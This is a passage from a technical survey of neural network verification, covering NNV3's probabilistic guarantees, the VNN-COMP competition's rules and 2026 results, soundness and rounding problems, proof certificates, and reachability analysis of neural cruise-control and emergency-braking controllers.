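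The number 9,230 follows from a short calculation. Let q be the score that a random input exceeds with a probability of exactly 0.1%. The coverage is too low only if the score picked in step 5 is below q. Suppose the program picks the second-largest of m scores. This score is below q only if at most one of the m scores exceeds q, which has the probability

0.999ᵐ + m × 0.001 × 0.999ᵐ⁻¹.

For m = 9,230 the two terms are about 0.0000976 and 0.0009018, and their sum, 0.0009994, is just within the permitted 0.1%. For m = 9,229 the sum is slightly too large. Tumlin and colleagues do not state which score they used, but the second-largest gives exactly this m, and the examples in the documentation use it too. The largest score would need only 6,905 samples, but the second-largest tends to give a smaller set because it is usually less extreme.

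This calculation does not depend on the size of the network, which only has to be run many times. Segmentation networks benefit most. For one standard set of street scenes, the output has 720 by 960 pixels with 12 scores each, or about 8.3 million numbers. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) developed the surrogate method for such cases in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*. Without a surrogate, the set would be a simple box around the average output, which is far too loose in so many dimensions. Hashemi and colleagues also train the surrogate to predict the output only along the few main directions in which it varies.

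However, the result does not prove safety. The surrogate's reachable set covers every input, but the limit on its error is calculated only from random inputs. If one input in a million leads to an unsafe output, there is a 99% chance that none of the 9,230 calibration inputs does. Missing such rare inputs hardly matters if disturbances are random, as with sensor noise, and the chosen distribution describes them well.

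An attacker, though, looks for the inputs that random sampling misses. Many attacks push each pixel to one end of its permitted range. If just ten pixels are sampled uniformly, the chance that every one lands in the twentieth of its range nearest the end the attacker wants is about one in ten trillion. TinyYOLO's input images have many thousands of pixels, so the chance is far smaller for them.

Randomized smoothing, another statistical method, by contrast gives a guarantee that covers the worst input in the set. But the guarantee applies to a modified network that averages its answers over random noise, not to the original network.

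NNV users also need to check the coverage and confidence settings. VeriVITAL's *Conformal Prediction Setup* gives the default for each as 99%, which allows ten times as many random inputs to fall outside the set as in the TinyYOLO test. If any step in an analysis is probabilistic, the final answer is too, even though NNV3 represents the enlarged set as an ordinary star.

### What NNV3 does not handle

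NNV3 cannot analyse attention layers, which are central to language models and many recent image models. VeriVITAL's *Supported Architectures & Layers* lists the Vision Transformer, an image model built on attention, among the supported networks, but its list of 48 layer types contains no attention layer. Tumlin and colleagues state that attention is not yet supported and that work on it has started. An attention layer multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which creates many more products of uncertain values like the αβ in the ModelStar example. NNV3 also does not support autoregressive models, which generate output piece by piece and feed each piece back in as input.

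ModelStar works only for fully connected and two-dimensional convolutional layers. It assumes that the network computes with ordinary floating-point numbers after loading the rounded parameters, but many small devices also round every intermediate result. Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge that specialised tools may do better than NNV3 on particular problems. The group is rewriting the tool in Python, as n2v, for users who do not work in Matlab.

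## VNN-COMP, the competition the two groups help run

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs many tools on the same problems every year, whereas developers mostly publish tests that their own tool can finish. Johnson and Bak, whose groups are behind NNV and nnenum, are the competition's general chairs, and both groups also compete in it.

### From hybrid systems to network verifiers

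Both chairs came to neural networks from hybrid systems, and Stony Brook University's *Stanley Bak* still lists both subjects as his interests. Hybrid-systems researchers already had a yearly "friendly competition" at ARCH, their workshop on applied verification, in which groups apply their tools to shared problems and publish the results in a joint report. VNN-COMP followed this model. According to its website, it grew out of a 2019 symposium on neural network verification. The first edition, in 2020, listed 18 intended participants, and nnenum was the only tool to solve every ACAS Xu case.

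Bak, Johnson and Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the report on the 2021 edition. By 2026 the committee had a dozen members. Besides the two general chairs, they were:

- evaluation: Christopher Brix and Konstantin Kaulen (RWTH Aachen University), Tobias Ladner and Lukas Koller (Technical University of Munich)
- test problems: Edoardo Manino (University of Manchester) and Thomas Flinkow (Maynooth University)
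- report: Haoze Wu (Amherst College) and Hai Duong (George Mason University)
- papers: ThanhVu Nguyen (George Mason University)
- publicity: Ben Wooding (Vanderbilt University)

Ladner and Koller work with Matthias Althoff on CORA, the reachability toolbox, so they come from the hybrid-systems community too.

Teams take part remotely. They need not attend the conference where the organisers present the results, according to Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026). In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, four of them from the two general chairs' groups.

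### How a tool receives a question

Every tool reads the network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained networks, and the question from a file in VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes the violation to look for. Take the small network from the earlier sections, with inputs between −1 and 1, and suppose that outputs of 2.5 or more are unsafe. The file then contains the conditions

−1 ≤ X₀ ≤ 1,  −1 ≤ X₁ ≤ 1,  Y₀ ≥ 2.5,

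where X₀ and X₁ are the inputs and Y₀ is the output. The tool answers "unsat" if no input satisfies all the conditions, which means that the network is safe. It answers "sat" if some input does, and must then supply that input.

The first version of VNN-LIB borrowed part of an existing language for logic solvers. Ladner and colleagues write that it had no precise syntax, so every team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. It also could not express questions about two networks at once, such as whether a compressed network agrees with the original. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Cordeiro, Daggitt, Johnson and eight colleagues argue that the field has focused on algorithms and neglected this kind of language support.

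VNN-LIB 2.0 came out in 2026. It has a formal grammar and allows nonlinear conditions and multiple networks. All 24 sets of test problems in that year's main track came in both versions, while four of the six sets in the second track came only in version 2.0.

### Machines, time limits and points

The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. A team can choose 64 virtual processor cores without a graphics processor, or fewer cores with one. Each case has a time limit, and the limits within a set of problems can total at most six hours. The 186 ACAS Xu cases therefore get 116 seconds each. Since 2024, faster answers have not scored higher.

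A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer scores zero. A tool that guesses gains points on average only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time, because 0.9375 × 10 = 0.0625 × 150.

The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each set of problems scores 100. In 2026, for example, nnenum answered questions from safeNLP, a set of 1,080 cases about networks that classify sentences. It got 841 right, which earned 8,410 points. Another 54 answers cost it 8,100 points, leaving 310. The two best tools answered every question correctly and earned 10,800 points, so the score was

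100 × 310 / 10,800 = 2.9.

Without the 54 penalties, the score would have been 77.9. A negative total counts as zero, and the final ranking uses the sum of the scores for all the sets.

Because of the scaling, a set of 12 cases counts as much as a set of 1,080. One correct answer on the smallest set, which concerns safety certificates for controllers, is worth 8.3 points in the final ranking, while one on safeNLP is worth less than 0.1. A tool also scores zero on every set it skips. nnenum earned all its 2026 points on 11 of the 24 sets, so its ranking partly reflects how few kinds of network it supports.

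### Organisers with their own entries

Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report belong to a team with an entry: Bak (nnenum and vibecheck), Johnson and Wooding (NNV and its successor n2v), Ladner (CORA), Nguyen (NeuralSAT) and Kaulen (SuperSimple). Teams also propose many of the test problems and vote on which sets of problems go into the main track. A set needs support from at least half the participants.

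Several rules limit how much organisers can favour their own tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams choose their tools' settings before the final test cases become public. Anyone who proposes problems must supply a program that generates the cases from a random seed. The organisers publish the results and the scoring scripts, and in 2026 they also published the evaluation platform. If two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the proposed counterexample, so the outcome does not depend on anyone's judgement.

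Random seeds don't prevent developers from tuning their tools to benchmarks whose questions never change, such as ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning as one idea for future editions.

The results show little sign of favouritism. CORA came eighth on the image problems that its own team proposed. Bak's group helped propose a set of image-generating networks, on which nnenum solved one case out of 21, although vibecheck tied for first place. α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Neither general chair has a part in it, but *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists Brix, one of the organisers, among the people who had worked on it.

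### The star tools' results

In 2024 nnenum came fourth of eight and NNV fifth. NeVer2, a tool from the University of Genoa that also uses star sets, came sixth. In 2025 NNV came fifth of seven and nnenum sixth, although the two would have swapped places under another scoring scheme that Kaulen and colleagues considered. The table shows the main track in 2026, which had 3,373 cases and a maximum score of 2,400.

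| Place | Tool | Score | Proved safe | Violations found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
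| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The star tools still do well on the problems they were built for. nnenum proved all 139 safe ACAS Xu cases, as many as the winner, and NNV proved 130. The tools do worse on large image networks. NNV and nnenum both attempted the 18 cases for VGG16, the photograph classifier from the ImageStar experiments, and solved none, while α,β-CROWN proved all of them.

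NNV's score probably includes answers that are not proofs. The NNV team states that it also entered its probabilistic method, the only part of NNV that uses a graphics processor. A probabilistic "unsat" (safe) answer earns the same ten points as a proof, and the results do not separate the two. On CIFAR-100, a set of problems with small colour photographs, NNV reported 93 of 200 cases safe, more than PyRAT did. But in the NNV3 experiments of the same year, star methods proved none of the 30 OVAL21 photograph problems. No other tool contradicted any of NNV's answers.

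### Why bound propagation overtook linear programs

Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois leads the α,β-CROWN team, which began work in 2020. In 2024 the team came first on every set of problems in both tracks, according to Illinois ECE's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. Its tool uses branch and bound. It computes a bound on the output, splits the problem where the bound is too loose, and tries again on the pieces. nnenum's refinement works in much the same way, but α,β-CROWN normally computes its bounds without linear programs.

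Consider the small network again,

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Replacing each ReLU with the triangle's upper line, 1 + z/2, gives y ≤ 2 + x₁, so the upper bound is 3, the same as for the over-approximate star. In a deeper network, the program starts at the output and replaces each layer in turn with such lines until only the inputs remain. This takes little more than matrix multiplication, and the signs of the coefficients determine which end of each input's range gives the largest value.

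By default, the method is looser than a star because it uses only one line below each neuron. α,β-CROWN compensates by adjusting the line's slope. For an unstable neuron, ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for every α from 0 to 1. In an earlier example, ReLU(z₁) − z₁ is never negative. With z₁ between −2 and 2, the adjustable line gives this expression a lower bound of −2(1 − α), which is −2 for α = 0, the choice in the DeepPoly example, and exactly 0 for α = 1. The program adjusts all the slopes together, taking small steps in the direction that tightens the bound, much as one trains a network.

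Splitting adds a constraint, which simple bound propagation would ignore. Suppose that a split has established x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and the program needs the maximum of 2x₁ + x₂. Over the whole input box, this is 3. But x₁ + x₂ is not positive, so subtracting any multiple β ≥ 0 of it cannot lower the result:

2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂).

For β = 1, the right-hand side is x₁, which is at most 1. A linear program would find the same maximum, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

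Every permitted α and β gives a valid bound, so the program can stop as soon as the bound is good enough. It can also process thousands of pieces at once, because they all need the same kind of matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly. The usual algorithms for linear programs are much harder to speed up this way because they take many steps that depend on each other. The program has to make more splits because its bounds are rougher, but each split takes far less computation.

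For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses an exact method related to linear programming. In 2024, the tools in second to fifth place all ran without a graphics processor, so the hardware doesn't fully explain the rankings. By 2026 the top eight tools all had one, although NNV used it only for its probabilistic method.

SuperSimple is a useful comparison for nnenum because both ran on the same type of machine, without a graphics processor. Kaulen wrote it as a minimal baseline that searches for a counterexample, tries bound propagation and then stops without splitting. It solved more cases than nnenum (1,551 against 1,378), partly because it entered more benchmark sets. On a set of malware classifiers that both entered, SuperSimple proved 120 cases safe and nnenum proved 79.

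On CORA's image problems, however, SuperSimple and nnenum each proved 21 cases, while SuperSimple found 126 violations and nnenum found one. nnenum therefore loses many points because its search for counterexamples is weak, as König had already noticed on photographs, and this loss is unrelated to linear programs.

### What a penalty can mean

Ladner and colleagues count penalties under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. A tool receives a penalty for declaring a network safe when another tool has a valid counterexample, or for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample, even if the network is unsafe. A false proof could lead someone to use an unsafe network, while a missing counterexample may only be a formatting error.

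Agate's 955 penalties are mostly harmless. Its developer, David Shriver, found a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for output. The cause of nnenum's 58 penalties is less clear. Of these, 54 came from safeNLP, two from the malware classifiers, and one each from ACAS Xu and the safety certificates. In the ACAS Xu case, seven other tools found valid counterexamples, so nnenum either declared an unsafe network safe or returned a bad counterexample. In safeNLP, nnenum found valid counterexamples for 579 of the 662 unsafe cases. The remaining 83 could include all 54 penalties, so either explanation is possible there too.

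The penalties did not decide nnenum's place. If it had left all 58 questions unanswered, its total would have been about 617, still eleventh.

A tool can avoid penalties without proving anything. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values. Its developer calls its "unsat" answers "high-confidence but unsound". It still got full marks on two sets of problems because all its answers there happened to match those of the proper verifiers.

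The organizers usually do not know the right answers in advance, so a false proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou was unsound on a set of vision transformers. Brix and colleagues report that Gurobi, the commercial solver Marabou used, could declare a problem impossible when a counterexample should exist. On the same set in 2026, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 cases safe, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT may well be right, but the only evidence is that no other tool found a violation. Its answers lowered the winner's score on that set from 100 to 61.5.

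Two sets of problems in the 2026 main track address this gap. Manino built one of them, SAT ReLU, by translating 3-SAT formulas with known answers into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof. Half of the 100 formulas have a solution. NNV and n2v found solutions for all 50 of these but could not prove any of the others unsolvable, while nnenum proved three unsolvable.

The other set contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), Zhou, Xu and colleagues note that existing test problems lack known answers, and they train networks to have violations that ordinary attacks miss. The published version, *SoundnessBench* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025), reports bugs in leading verifiers. In 2026 the α,β-CROWN team proposed such a set for the competition, and the team's own tool received its only penalty on that set.

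### Rounding errors

Computers store most neural network numbers with about seven significant digits. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore compute slightly different outputs for the same network.

Most verifiers assume that a network computes with exact arithmetic, so their proofs do not strictly cover the program that runs. To address this, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) used general software verifiers, which analyse the code, including its rounding, in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. The verifiers solved only about 11% of the test problems and gave wrong verdicts on about 3%.

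A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The PyRAT team, from the French research institute CEA-List, says its tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic. In 2026 the team limited this statement to ordinary processors, but PyRAT competed on a machine with a graphics processor.

Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it missed the conditions by a small tolerance. This could turn a safe problem into an unsafe one, so that a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both be right. The 2026 rules are stricter:

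1. The input must satisfy its conditions exactly.
2. The organisers run the network on this input with a fixed version of the software. If the output also satisfies its conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "unsat" receives a penalty.
3. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample cannot be used against other tools.

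Suppose the small network's output must stay below 2.00005. The network is safe because its maximum output is 2. A tool that proves the network safe earns ten points, but so does a tool that returns the input (1, 0) as a counterexample, because the output there is only 0.00005 below the limit.

This seems to have happened in 2026. On 50 questions about adaptive cruise control in the second track, α,β-CROWN reported 34 as safe, while vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations. Since 34 + 17 = 51, at least one question received opposite answers, yet none of the three tools was penalized.

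### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting an "unsat" answer usually means trusting the whole verifier. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require proofs for these answers too.

Such proofs can use Farkas' lemma, which says that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply each by some non-negative number and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. For example, if outputs of 2.5 or more are unsafe in the small network, a violation on the path with both neurons on, where y = 2x₁, would need x₁ ≤ 1 and 2x₁ ≥ 2.5. Doubling the first inequality gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, and adding the second gives 2.5 ≤ 2. The multipliers, 2 and 1, are a certificate that this path is safe.

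Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which a program can do with exact fractions. A proof for a whole network needs a certificate for every piece and a check that the pieces cover all inputs. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs and formally verified it, so users no longer have to trust Marabou's search or its rounding. Bound propagation could in principle supply certificates too, because its β values are multipliers of the same kind. Even a perfect certificate covers only the network computed in exact arithmetic, not the rounded calculations of the program that runs it.

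### n2v

n2v is the Vanderbilt group's Python successor to NNV, and 2026 was its first competition. It works directly with PyTorch, the most common software for training networks, and needs neither Matlab nor a commercial solver. It offers exact and over-approximate stars, zonotopes, boxes and the probabilistic method. It also solves linear programs in batches with a free solver and searches for violations with a gradient-based attack.

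It is not yet a replacement for NNV. It found 1,045 violations to NNV's 963, but proved only 632 cases safe to NNV's 1,028. It proved 80 of the 139 safe cases on ACAS Xu and none on the CIFAR-100 photographs. But it solved all 72 cases on a set of digit images with realistic distortions, where NNV solved 57, and 39 of the 50 cruise-control questions, where NNV solved 19.

### vibecheck

Bak and Doug Wehbe built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning they described what they wanted and left most of the programming to the AI. The tool combines bound propagation with adjustable slopes, zonotopes, star sets, an exact solver and a branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor. Bak published an account of the project, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*, in July 2026.

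After two months of work, vibecheck came second, within 3% of the score of α,β-CROWN, which had been in development for six years. It scored 100 on 15 of the 24 sets in the main track, including ACAS Xu, where it solved all 186 cases. It solved one of these cases in 4.9 seconds, while nnenum took 77.5. It fell furthest behind the winner on traffic signs, where it found 22 violations and α,β-CROWN found 36.

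An AI wrote the verifier vibecheck, which found 1,161 violations in the main track. The organisers checked the counterexamples by running the networks. Its 1,947 proofs are harder to trust because they depend on the code being correct. The best evidence for them comes from problems with known answers. vibecheck solved all 100 SAT ReLU cases. On the hidden counterexamples, it found 39 violations, left seven cases open, and did not declare any unsafe network safe.

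No other tool refuted vibecheck's proofs, but this is weaker evidence because vibecheck and α,β-CROWN share important methods and so could share mistakes, especially if the AI had learned from the public code of earlier verifiers. Developers can look for such mistakes as ACT does, by running the network on sample inputs and checking that every neuron's value lies within the computed bounds. This quickly exposes gross errors but may miss one that affects only a few inputs.

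Certificates would be the strongest safeguard. If vibecheck produced one for every proof, a small, formally verified checker could confirm it without anyone having to read the AI's code. Tools written by people need the same check, as Marabou's false proofs in 2024 show. In the 2026 main track, the tool that Bak's group had developed over six years received 58 penalties, while the one the group built with Claude Code received none.

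## Neural network controllers for cruise control and emergency braking

VNN-COMP tests networks on their own. A network that controls a car, however, runs many times a second, and every output affects the next input. Control engineers call the controlled object the plant and describe it with equations of motion. The controller and the plant form a closed loop, which repeats four steps:

1. Sensors measure the state of the plant, such as the distance to the car ahead.
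2. The network computes a command from the measurements, such as an acceleration.
3. The actuators hold this command for one control period, often a tenth of a second.
4. The plant moves according to its equations, and the sensors measure again.

The aim is now to prove that the plant never enters an unsafe state, and proving a property of the network alone is not enough. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network commands full braking whenever an obstacle is within 30 metres. Under full braking, the car in the braking study below needs about v²/25 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. At 25 m/s that is 25 metres, and the car stops in time. At 30 m/s it is 36 metres, and the car hits the obstacle even though the network braked as proved. A single bad command may also do no harm. If a car wrongly accelerates at 5 m/s² for a tenth of a second, it gains only 0.5 m/s before the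 network can correct the mistake.

### The algorithm for one control period

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, extended the star method to closed loops. In the simplest case the plant is linear and moves in steps of one control period,

x′ = Ax + Bu,

where x is the current state, u is the command, x′ is the state one period later, and A and B are fixed matrices. Starting from a star ⟨c, V, P⟩ of possible states, NNV does the following:

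1. It passes the star through the network with the exact algorithm. This gives one star of commands ⟨cⱼ, Vⱼ, Pⱼ⟩ for each path.
2. For each of these stars, it selects the states that lead to those commands. They are the states whose weights satisfy Pⱼ, which consists of P and the sign constraints of the path.
3. It advances the plant, which gives the star ⟨Ac + Bcⱼ, AV + BVⱼ, Pⱼ⟩.

The last step is exact because states and commands share the same weights α. The state c + Vα produces the command cⱼ + Vⱼα, so the next state is A(c + Vα) + B(cⱼ + Vⱼα), which is again linear in α. As in Hylaa, the result covers only the end of each period.

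With a linear plant, the loop is equivalent to one long ReLU network. Running a 100-neuron controller for fifty periods amounts to a network of 5,000 neurons, and the number of stars can multiply in every period. NNV therefore also has an over-approximate mode, which finds the smallest box around all the stars after each period and continues from that box.

Nonlinear plants do not allow exact analysis. If a car's speed is 30 + α, with α between −1 and 1, its air resistance depends on

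(30 + α)² = 900 + 60α + α²,

and no star can represent the α² exactly. NNV hands this part to CORA, the reachability toolbox from Munich. CORA divides the control period into many short steps. In each step it replaces the equations with a linear approximation, here 900 + 60α, and adds an interval that contains the error, here 0 to 1. The results are zonotopes, which also cover the times between measurements. NNV feeds the last one back into the network to compute the next command. Zonotopes cannot store the cuts that the network analysis made, so this step loses them.

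### How errors build up

The shared weights matter because a small error in one period becomes part of the starting set for the next. Take a plant with one variable, x′ = x + u, and a network that computes

u = ½ ReLU(−x) − ½ ReLU(x),

which equals −x/2. The controller halves x in every period. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one period and between −0.25 and 0.25 after two.

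A star represents the state as x = α. For α ≥ 0 the command is −α/2 and the next state is α/2, and the same holds for α ≤ 0, so the two stars together give the correct range. A program that computed the range of commands, −0.5 to 0.5, without tracking which state leads to which command would have to add every command to every state. It would add u = 0.5 to x = 1, for example, although the controller only commands 0.5 at x = −1. The computed range would grow to ±1.5 after one period and ±2.25 after two. After ten periods it would be about ±58, although the system is stable and the true range is about ±0.001.

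NNV's over-approximate mode also loses some of this information when it puts a box around the stars, such as the fact that the cars closest to the obstacle are also the slowest. But it keeps the link between state and command within each period, and it still computes the exact range in the example above.

### Adaptive cruise control

In the 2020 paper on NNV, Tran and colleagues analysed a car with adaptive cruise control (the "ego car"). It drives at a set speed of 30 m/s unless it gets too close to the car in front (the "lead car"). The controller is a ReLU network with five layers of 20 neurons, and its control period is 0.1 seconds.

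The model has six variables, namely the position x, speed v and acceleration γ of each car. For each car,

dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = γ,  dγ/dt = −2γ + 2a − μv²,

where a is the commanded acceleration. The actual acceleration follows the command with a delay of about half a second. The last term stands for friction, with μ = 0.0001. For the linear version, they set μ to zero and converted the equations into steps of 0.1 seconds.

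The distance between the cars must always be at least

10 + 1.4 × (speed of the ego car),

which is 52 metres at 30 m/s. "Unsafe" therefore means that the ego car follows too closely, which may be far from a collision.

At the start, the lead car is at 90 to 92 metres and the ego car at 30 to 31, so they are 59 to 62 metres apart. The ego car drives at 30 to 30.5 m/s. The lead car's driver suddenly brakes with a commanded acceleration of −5 m/s², and the verification checks whether the ego car keeps the required distance for the next five seconds. The table shows the over-approximate results for different initial speeds of the lead car.

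| Lead car's speed (m/s) | Linear plant | Seconds | Nonlinear plant | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 30 | safe | 9.6 | unsafe | 347 |
| 28 to 29 | safe | 9.5 | unsafe | 278 |
| 27 to 28 | safe | 9.8 | unsafe | 290 |
| 26 to 27 | unsafe | 17.8 | unsafe | 316 |
| 25 to 26 | unsafe | 19.2 | unsafe | 306 |
| 24 to 25 | unsafe | 18.1 | unsafe | 372 |

The "unsafe" results are real violations, which NNV found by simulating the model. The slower lead cars also leave the controller little time. With a lead car at 24 m/s, the gap is closing by about six metres per second when that car starts to brake, and the gap is only six to ten metres longer than required.

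The nonlinear analysis took almost 23 times as long. Tran and colleagues, who had trained the network on the linear model, were surprised by the results and concluded that a little friction was enough to make the network unsafe. They warn that controllers trained in simulation may fail on real systems.

The warning is sensible, but friction seems too weak to explain the results. At 30 m/s it changes a car's acceleration by 0.045 m/s², which shifts the car by less than 0.6 metres in five seconds. It also slows the faster car more, so it tends to widen the gap when the ego car is catching up. By comparison, a lead car that starts at 29 m/s instead of 27 gets up to ten metres further in five seconds, and the linear system was safe even at 27. Unless the network is extremely sensitive to tiny changes in its inputs, the two experiments probably differed in some other way too.

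The 2019 paper contains a milder test with the same nonlinear equations. The lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead, travelling at about 32 m/s, and brakes at −2 m/s². Tran and colleagues divided the lead car's starting positions into ten two-metre slices and compared four controllers.

| Controller | Slices proved safe | Seconds per slice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 20 neurons | 9 | 210 to 265 |
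| 5 layers of 20 neurons | 10 | 289 to 360 |
| 7 layers of 20 neurons | 7 | 393 to 598 |
| 10 layers of 20 neurons | 5 | 1,762 to 3,852 |

They remark that large controllers are not necessarily good at keeping the system safe. But random simulations produced no violations for any of the four controllers in these slices, even with the lead car 20 metres closer. Violations appeared only when the cars started only slightly further apart than the rule requires. The larger networks may well be just as safe here but harder to analyse, since each additional layer adds to the over-approximation.

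### Emergency braking

The main study in the 2019 paper concerns a car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead and has to stop. Tran and colleagues trained the controller in CARLA, a driving simulator, by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. In each of 1,000 training runs, the car started about 100 metres from the obstacle at 90 to 100 km/h. Its score depended only on how the run ended, with a penalty for a collision, based on the force of the impact, and another for stopping more than five metres short.

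The trained controller has two inputs, distance and speed, two hidden layers with 50 and 30 neurons, and one output, the braking force. A second network with 80 neurons converts force and speed into an acceleration u. The rest of the plant is linear, with a control period of 1/15 of a second:

d′ = d − v/15,  v′ = v + u/15.

The second network takes the braking force and the speed as a pair, so it is especially important to track which forces occur with which speeds. The older polytope method computes the two sets separately and has to allow every combination. For starting distances of 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 m/s, its error grew very rapidly after two periods, as did that of simple intervals. The over-approximate star method had almost no error for 45 periods and very little for the next five. It took 104 seconds to analyse all 50, compared with 831 seconds for the exact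 analysis.

To be safe, the car must always have a time to collision (the time until impact if it keeps its current acceleration) longer than the time full braking would take, which is about v/12.5 seconds at a speed of v m/s. At 25 m/s, this is two seconds. A car that is not yet braking covers 50 metres in that time, so the rule requires twice the 25 metres it needs to stop.

NNV proved that the car satisfies this rule for 60 periods, or four seconds. In a simulation from almost the same starting point, the car took 8.5 seconds to stop, 1.9 metres from the obstacle, so the proof does not cover the whole stop. The proof shows that full braking after four seconds would still prevent a collision, but the network may brake more gently.

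Tran and colleagues then looked for the highest safe speed at each distance by raising the speed until NNV could no longer prove safety over 50 periods. The last column of the table follows from the stopping distance v²/25, measured from the near end of each range.

| Distance (m) | Highest speed proved safe (m/s) | Highest speed at which full braking suffices (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 4 | 16 |
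| 20 to 30 | 7 | 22 |
| 30 to 40 | 8 | 27 |
| 40 to 50 | 10 | 32 |
| 50 to 60 | 15 | 35 |
| 60 to 70 | 19 | over 35 |
| 70 to 80 | 21 | over 35 |
| 80 to 90 | 24 | over 35 |
| 90 to 100 | 26 | over 35 |

At short distances, the speeds proven safe are only about a third of what the brakes allow. Part of the difference comes from the stricter safety rule and perhaps from over-approximation, but the controller's training also never included starts close to an obstacle. A table like this is more useful to an engineer than a single verdict of "safe" because it shows where to retrain the network or let another system take over.

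All these results assume that the sensors measure distance and speed correctly and that the model matches the car. Tran and colleagues found good agreement between the model and the CARLA simulator, but this doesn't show that the model matches a real car.

### Other ways to close the loop

NNV analyses the network with one method and the plant with another. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, instead turned the network into a hybrid system, so that one existing tool could analyse the whole loop. Their method needs smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. For a fixed z, the function g(t) = σ(zt) satisfies

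dg/dt = z g(1 − g),  g(0) = ½.

Solving this differential equation from t = 0 to t = 1 therefore computes σ(z). A network with L layers of N neurons becomes a hybrid automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N variables. The automaton processes the layers in order, during which the plant's time does not advance.

Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig to prove that one network drives an underpowered car up a hill and that another steers a small quadrotor to its goal without hitting obstacles. Verisig's running time grew in proportion to the number of layers. A method based on piecewise linear approximation was faster on small networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers. Verisig does not handle ReLU, which has a corner at zero.

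Flow*, one of the tools behind Verisig, represents sets as Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval for the remaining error, such as

2 + 3α + α² ± 0.01.

Unlike a star, a Taylor model can contain α² or the product of two weights, which suits nonlinear plants, but it has no constraints for splitting a set at a ReLU neuron. Sherlock, another tool, approximates the network itself by a polynomial over the current set of states, bounds the error and passes the result to Flow*. State and command are then polynomials in the same variables, so the analysis keeps the link between them. In 2019, Tran and colleagues called this probably the fastest and most scalable approach, since it could analyse 50 periods with a 500-neuron controller in 18 minutes.

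Later methods preserve the link in other ways. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, add constraints to zonotopes, which makes them much like stars, and also get exact results for linear plants. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, track the symbols that the network and the plant share, so the program can identify a common source of uncertainty many steps later. They extend this from linear expressions to polynomials.

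### The ARCH competition

The friendly competition at the ARCH workshop has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019, and NNV was a regular participant. In 2022, CORA and a tool called POLAR joined NNV and JuliaReach, a set of reachability programs written in Julia (Manzanas Lopez, 2022). Manzanas Lopez (2024) lists NNV among five tools and notes that it had become much faster on one of the problems. NNV took part again the following year, as Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*.

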